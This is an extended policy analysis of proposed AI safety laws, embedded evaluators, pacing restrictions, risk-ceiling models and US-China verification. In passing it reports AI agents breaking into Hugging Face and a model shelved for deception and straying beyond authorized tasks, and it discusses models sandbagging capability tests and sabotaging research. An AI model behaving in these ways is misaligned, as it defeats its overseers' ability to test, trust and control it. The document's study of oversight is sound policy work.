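| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Licensed private assessors | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocked release, civil penalties and liability |

The SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is its timetable. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, most of its protections would begin in September 2028.

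All three bills will be hard to pass. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump, who prefers what he calls "self-policing", could veto their bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy argued that the act would give companies clear rules and "an outside set of eyes".

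### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers see a model only briefly, just before its release. An evaluator embedded in the company could follow a training run, read incident reports and see how staff use unreleased models.

In late May, more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board. An evaluator who knew of this and had a duty to report it might have forced the company to investigate, but only if the evaluator had recognized the warning that OpenAI's own staff missed.

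At the UK's AI summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the British testing institute that access. The institute has since tested several leading models, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit or withdraw it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) therefore calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company. The SAFE AI Act would give this role to government evaluators.

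Bank supervision offers a precedent for overseeing AI developers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, keeps examiners at the largest national banks all year. The examiners have the legal right to inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks pay for this supervision through fees but cannot choose their examiners.

The precedent also shows that identifying a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on problems they had identified. AI evaluators would need the power to pause a risky activity, or a quick way to reach someone who can.

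Evaluators would bring some risks. They might grow too friendly with the people they work beside, or hope for a job at the company. Each would also give foreign spies another person to recruit. Regulators could rotate evaluators between companies and restrict their later employment, but rotation would spread trade secrets unless strict confidentiality rules applied.

### When antitrust law blocks a safety agreement

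If Congress does not act, developers could try to write a common standard themselves. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. However, the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually share safety research and agree on test methods. But if they agreed to delay new models or limit their compute, they would be restricting what they sell, much as a cartel does.

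Good intentions are a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous.

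Encouragement from Trump would not be enough to protect AI developers from antitrust suits either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

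Congress can protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 already does this for companies that share information about software vulnerabilities and incidents, and the June draft of a federal AI bill would have renewed it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A similar protection for AI could cover warnings about dangerous model behavior and agreements to meet the same safety tests. The Defense Production Act has also long let presidents approve certain voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and it gives companies that follow the approved plan a defense against antitrust claims.

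A broad antitrust exemption could protect a cartel. Companies might delay models to keep prices high, or write standards that newcomers could not meet. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the exemption to named safety measures, giving it an end date and requiring officials to attend the meetings. Embedded evaluators could also help by telling each company whether its competitors were keeping an agreement, without revealing those competitors' product plans.

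A binding law would largely avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to pass a test before release, each company would delay to comply with the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

### Models built for the military

A standard that exempted military projects could also move the race into them. If a developer had to wait for approval before using a new model unless it built the model under a defense contract, it could train the model for the Pentagon first, learn from it, and later adapt it for civilian customers. A model that escaped during the defense work could do as much damage as any other.

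The accord makes no clear exception for military models. But its companies promise only that their models will not hack systems "in unintended ways", which would still allow a cyber unit to use them for intended attacks.

The July FRONTIER bill excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as does California's law. This exclusion is reasonable if it only means that developers need not treat a lawful military operation as an accident to prevent. But a developer could argue that all its work on a classified model is lawful federal activity, and might then leave the danger of losing control of that model out of its safety framework. A court could reject this argument, but Congress could settle the matter by writing the exclusion more narrowly.

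Exempting military models from the MONITOR Act's licensing rules and the SAFE AI Act's government testing would leave a larger gap, because companies would have more to gain by avoiding these requirements. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act does not mention military models, so whether the act covers them will depend on its final wording.

The results of military tests can reasonably be kept secret, so secrecy is not a good reason to skip the tests. Evaluators with security clearances could check classified models for the same dangers as commercial ones and report to senior officials and congressional committees. If a war left no time for the full process, a named official could sign a temporary waiver and take responsibility for it. Commanders have as much reason as any customer to want a model that stays under control, though Hegseth might see even this system as another barrier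 to remove.

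## Staged restrictions on frontier development

A staged restriction limits how fast developers can build stronger models. It takes effect or tightens when a model reaches a set capability, risk level or step in development. Without such a limit, developers could build stronger models faster than anyone learns to control them, even if Congress required the same safety tests for every frontier model, civilian or military. Most of the 2026 proposals aim at pacing, which would slow AI progress but not stop it.

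### From an open letter to a plan for Congress

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, had signed it (Nolan, 2026). By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

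The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Two groups answered within ten days. The Institute for Progress published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps worth taking even if a slowdown never proves necessary. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and presents four ways to slow American developers. The group thinks the government could impose the simplest of them almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

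In a New York State Assembly (2026) statement on September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately. The next week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down with its competitors, but that some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Amodei published his essay on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going beyond the July letter. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

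1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators permanent access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

On November 30, Amodei published a sequel that outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) lists the law's five parts: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, outside tests that let the government block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. The waiting period is the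 newest idea. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

### What sets off each limit, and what lifts it

Every staged restriction needs something that triggers it, a limit, a judge and a condition for lifting the limit. The main proposals fill in these parts differently:

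| Restriction | Trigger | Limit | Judge | Limit ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model reaches a set ability, for example in hacking | No further training or no release | The developer today; agencies or licensed testers under Amodei's plan | Safety and security have improved to match |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk passes a set level, such as 1% a month | The developer must slow down or add precautions | Outside assessors | The estimate falls below the ceiling |
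| Waiting period | A new frontier model finishes training | It may not help build the next model | The developer today; a government agency under Amodei's plan | 14 days have passed at Anthropic, or 60 to 90 under Amodei's plan |
| Limit on research compute | AI can fully automate software engineering | About 5% of compute for making AI more capable | Auditors inside the company | The government changes the shares after testing models |
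| Full pause | A government order | No work on improving frontier models | Auditors | A better restriction is ready |

**Capability thresholds** are easy to explain, but someone has to detect when a model crosses one. A company that wanted to avoid a limit could train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most such cases by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out any hidden skill, and by having AI search the company's records. The condition for lifting the limit is harder to define. Amodei would block models that reach a threshold without "corresponding improvements in safety and security", and somebody would have to decide which improvements correspond to which abilities.

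**Risk ceilings.** Here the judges estimate the danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average. The AI Futures Project's example is a ceiling of 1% a month for each company, where the risk is an irreversible takeover by AI. A risk that sounds small for one month adds up:

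**Chance of catastrophe after n months = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and 21% within two. With three such companies, the chance would be about 30% in a year and just over 50% in two. Companies might stay well below the ceiling in most months, but the rule would not require it.

The AI Futures Project admits that its suggested 1% ceiling is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group suggests 1% only because, in its worked example, the chance of a takeover is 75% if companies go at full speed and about 40% under a ceiling that still keeps the United States ahead of China.

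The main advantage of a risk ceiling is that it rewards companies for taking precautions as well as for slowing down. A company could continue development by switching to an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. However, the ceiling depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could press them for high ones. The assessors might also give too little weight to research that only makes AI safer years later.

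**Waiting periods.** A fixed wait slows a company most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company needs 30 days of work with each new model to build the next. Without a wait, it could build 12 generations of models a year. A 14-day wait would cut this to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. If each generation took 180 days of work, a 90-day wait would only cut the number from two a year to about 1.4. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

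The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may do AI research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, since the rule would hardly matter if they were right. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, which would give everyone else more time to react. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Anthropic exempts safety work from its waiting period, and a company could label a lot of ordinary research as safety work.

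**Limits on research compute.** The AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. In Gan's models, companies at full speed use 50% of their compute for capabilities research, and the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. Cutting that share to 5% would therefore slow research to about a third of full speed.

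Safety research is very difficult to distinguish from capability research, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that labeled capability research as safety work would then pay alone for results that all its competitors could use. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since otherwise they could use the customer share to improve their models.

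The weakness of a fixed percentage is that it adds most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. The AI Futures Project wants that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research.

The simplest version of a **full pause** requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This would leave none for research, so auditors would not have to judge what kind of research a company was doing. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

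The group would start strict pacing when AI is so useful that companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give it up. In August, its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to start strict pacing immediately, but all wanted the government to try a milder form.

### What companies have done on their own

OpenAI was the first to slow down publicly. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI gave a second reason, citing early findings suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, could reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release while it secured its research systems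 and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller ones gave more evidence of alignment, EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model due out in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, a few weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes its current system, in which a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by staff and another before public release. The company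 now also trains frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic has restricted its own development in two ways. For 14 days after training, a new model that advances the frontier may not do research on future models. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

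METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that markets will punish a company for any delay.

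These delays show that a frontier developer can slow down and stay in business. But each company decided for itself when to slow down and when it had done enough, and not every company slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up in August while OpenAI slowed, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies share a safety standard. In Gan's model of three racing companies, however, a slowdown by one company achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule could.

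### Why a regulator may be unable to keep two promises

A regulator imposing a common rule would want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the rule will not delay American developers long enough for a rival to overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. The deadline lets each milestone arrive at most 12 months late, so the takeoff can last up to 30 months. The ceiling limits the three companies' combined hazard to about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% each.

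Without any safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.8 a month. (A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate. At this rate, a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.) That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. In Gan's main estimate, a company that put all its compute into safety research could halve it every 2.9 months. The least time it needs is therefore:

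**5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months**

This fits easily into 30 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan estimates, each halving takes twice as long and the company needs 34 months, even if it does nothing but safety research. Below 57% of the estimated productivity, no schedule would let the company keep both promises.

The regulator must then either accept more delay or meet the deadline and let the hazard rise above the ceiling. Staying under the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months at the estimated productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need only about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

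Under fixed limits on compute, each milestone arrives on the same date however well safety research goes, but the level of danger at that point depends on how far the research has progressed. A government that worries most about China might prefer fixed limits because it would know in advance how much of its lead it was giving up, though not how much safety it was getting.

If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least 69% of the estimate, Gan finds a strategy that keeps both promises. The company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development path one year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so the research that would have taken half its compute takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers, however, get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of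 five years of service. Gan's results do not show whether any strategy works between 57% and 69%.

These percentages, like those in Gan's racing model, depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule and that somebody can measure the hazard, which no one can do today. Whatever the numbers, a strict ceiling conflicts with a deadline, because meeting the ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge and the deadline limits the time for acquiring it.

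### Too weak, or a gift to the leaders?

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think pacing is too weak. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". They argue that if nobody knows how to control such a system, building it more slowly only postpones the disaster.

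To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to recognize a superintelligent system before a company finished building it, which would require the same uncertain tests as any capability threshold. Unlike a pause, a permanent ban would have no condition for ending, even if researchers later found a reliable way to control such a system. An American ban would apply only to American developers.

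Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country, because if he would not, then China is not his real objection.

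Critics in the industry make nearly the opposite complaint. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let the leaders shut out everyone else. Others read the September essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

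Anthropic stands to gain from Amodei's plan. A company near the front keeps its place if everyone slows down together, and if research is limited to a share of each company's compute, the company with the most compute can still do the most research. But parts of the plan would cost Anthropic money. Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override stricter state rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the law. Rules that apply only to frontier developers also spare most start-ups. Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to have someone else write the details, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

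Le Pogam's stronger objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could extend the waiting period, and it could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president. This danger is real, since a federal court has already found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. It is also a reason to prefer restrictions that depend less on judgment. The AI Futures Project considers its own favorite, the risk ceiling, the easiest to abuse, because an assessor's estimate is a matter of opinion. A minimum share of compute for customers would be harder to abuse, because it is the same for every company and auditors can check it.

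### What the extra time must produce

Delay has drawbacks even if no rival catches up. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay is worthwhile only if the added safety of later models outweighs both the lost benefits and the danger of running today's models for longer.

Gan's model gives a test for the danger alone. A month of delay reduces the total risk if:

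**(share of later hazard removed by a month of research) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of running the current model for another month)**

At the start of the takeoff, the total remaining hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Delaying for a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of that hazard, or roughly 0.12. Running the current model for the extra month adds only 0.002, so the delay is well worth it. By month 16 of 18, a delay is no longer worthwhile, because the current model is itself dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for further research to make safer.

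This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the extra time to come late. The disagreement depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones, and on how much stronger models can speed up safety research. Gan tested a one-year pause, assuming that by the end research is three times as productive and half of what researchers learned at the start is useless. Under these assumptions, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to month nine. Waiting until then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start, so a government that starts too early loses little.

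If the research produces nothing, slowing down can make things worse. Gan finds that limits on compute would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. An early one-year pause would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would have more compute afterwards and would pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that making the same gain in capability faster is no more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that it could be more dangerous, because unused chips and untried methods pile up during a long pause, and a single project that broke the rules could use them to reach superintelligence within a week.

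Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have been a waste of time. Models then were not very good at acting on their own or deceiving people, and he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He would use an extra year or two to improve alignment, testing and interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model.

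Security may be the easiest benefit to obtain. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving protection against theft could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

Alignment is harder to measure, but regulators could still require a drop in harmful behavior before lifting a limit, like the one Anthropic found when it tried newer models in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, although such tests are imperfect. This requirement would give companies a reason to make progress on alignment, which a 90-day wait does not, because the wait ends on schedule whatever anyone has learned.

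Better measurements would also reduce the amount of service customers lose to restrictions. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69% of the estimate must impose the plan under which customers lose 13% of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out anything below the full estimate, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough to keep both promises, and customers would lose 4.1%.

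## Agreements between rival states

An American regulator can slow American developers, but only an agreement between governments could slow Chinese developers at the same time. Supporters of speed doubt that such an agreement is possible because they expect China to race whatever the United States does (the fourth premise of the race argument) and to cheat on anything it signs.

### Would China race regardless?

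Chinese state media attacked Amodei's September essay on pacing. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

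This is weak evidence that China would reject a fair agreement. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed and to tighten chip controls on China in the meantime. A Chinese government that wanted both countries to pause would still have reason to dislike that plan. The China Daily article also urged the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone.

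Chinese officials increasingly describe loss of control as a real danger. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

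Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States. Some of them believe it, and others may exaggerate the threat because they profit from it.

A country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, so China has reason to praise restraint even if it plans to keep racing. Holding back a strong Chinese model for safety reasons or admitting foreign inspectors would be much better evidence of willingness to slow down than an essay, because either step would require China to give something up. China's statements so far undermine the confident claim that it would never slow down, but they do not show that it would.

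Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt the United States. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### What the two governments have discussed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Bessent said the dialogue would aim above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first discussion took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

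Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the plan includes a channel for AI incidents and that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable agents. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would also share good practices for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

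Reuters' and VOA's accounts of the summit describe an understanding on military AI but no results from the dialogue. The two governments have therefore chosen subjects to discuss but have not announced any limit on how either country develops AI.

### Limits on military use

The understanding from Shenzhen is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this means neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer and reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. VOA points out that the written statements from the summit do not mention the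 agreement.

Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Both countries give up little by making this promise, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. Neither side gains much by cheating, so the promise may hold without inspections, at least until one side fears that a first strike could destroy its weapons before anyone can respond.

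Conventional weapons are a harder case, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. The Shenzhen understanding sets no such limits. A single drone strike is probably not a "major" operation, and inspectors could not easily check compliance, because a software update can let a drone strike without permission.

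On November 21, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

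Such rules could save many lives in war, but they would not make frontier development safer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not weapons, and no army had deployed them.

### Limits on development

The easiest agreement on development would be a promise to warn each other of accidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might suspect an attack by the US military, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1971 about accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon. Both sides usually gain from an honest warning, so the agreement would need little checking. But a government can report only the accidents it knows about, and the company responsible may not notice one quickly. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

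Britain wants many more countries to make commitments of this kind. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so any one of those governments could weaken the text or ignore it.

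Rendall and colleagues think shared safety research might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails, because it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. The United States would also benefit directly, since Americans would be harmed if China lost control of its AI. But methods for making models obey instructions also make them more useful, so each government would have to decide which results it could safely share.

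A stricter approach would limit the compute that anyone may use for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears superintelligence would kill everyone, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and monitor runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a cheater with a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24. But the treaty would also stop everyone from training new frontier models, and it would restrict some research.

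The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a later and less drastic pause. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, when it matches top human experts, then pause until 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Each country would end the pause if it caught the other cheating.

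Other proposals would replace the competitors with a single laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. Member countries would share its benefits, which would remove much of the reason to race. In 1946, the United States made a similar proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was in place. China could similarly object to a laboratory that American companies entered with better models and more chips. A single laboratory would also give spies a single target, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

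### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how much arms control depends on what inspectors can see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a whole class of missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts solved this problem with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off different neutron patterns, and inspectors could tell the missiles apart without dismantling them.

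The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspections might not have stopped the program, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

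The United States still had nuclear weapons, so Soviet cheating on arms agreements did not make it lose the Cold War. Cheating on an AI agreement would matter more if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead could be decisive. Even well-verified agreements last only as long as both governments want them. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

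### What inspectors would count

A large AI data center is as hard to hide as a missile silo, but judging what its computers are doing is as hard as judging what is inside a vaccine plant.

Inspectors would start with the chips. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare each factory's output with its sales. They could then visit data centers and check chips at random against a national register. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But random checks would not reveal chips that were never registered, such as the smuggled ones that China already uses.

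Each government could use satellites, electricity records and spies to find undeclared data centers. A site large enough to train a frontier model uses as much power as a city and needs heavy cooling. Smaller sites are easier to hide, so the agreement must limit how much a cheater could do by linking many of them.

The hardest part is checking what the declared chips do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it changes if anyone alters them. The developer also keeps a record of the training run, so that inspectors can later repeat a small part of it and check that the resulting weights match the recorded fingerprint.

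Inspection works best for pretraining, which follows a fixed plan. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because it looks to an inspector much like a model serving customers. An agreement could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training usually needs faster connections than serving customers does, but developers would look for training methods that need less communication.

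Even perfect records would not show whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that experts on both sides would accept. Treaty negotiators would therefore have to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and computing operations, and hope that these track the danger well enough.

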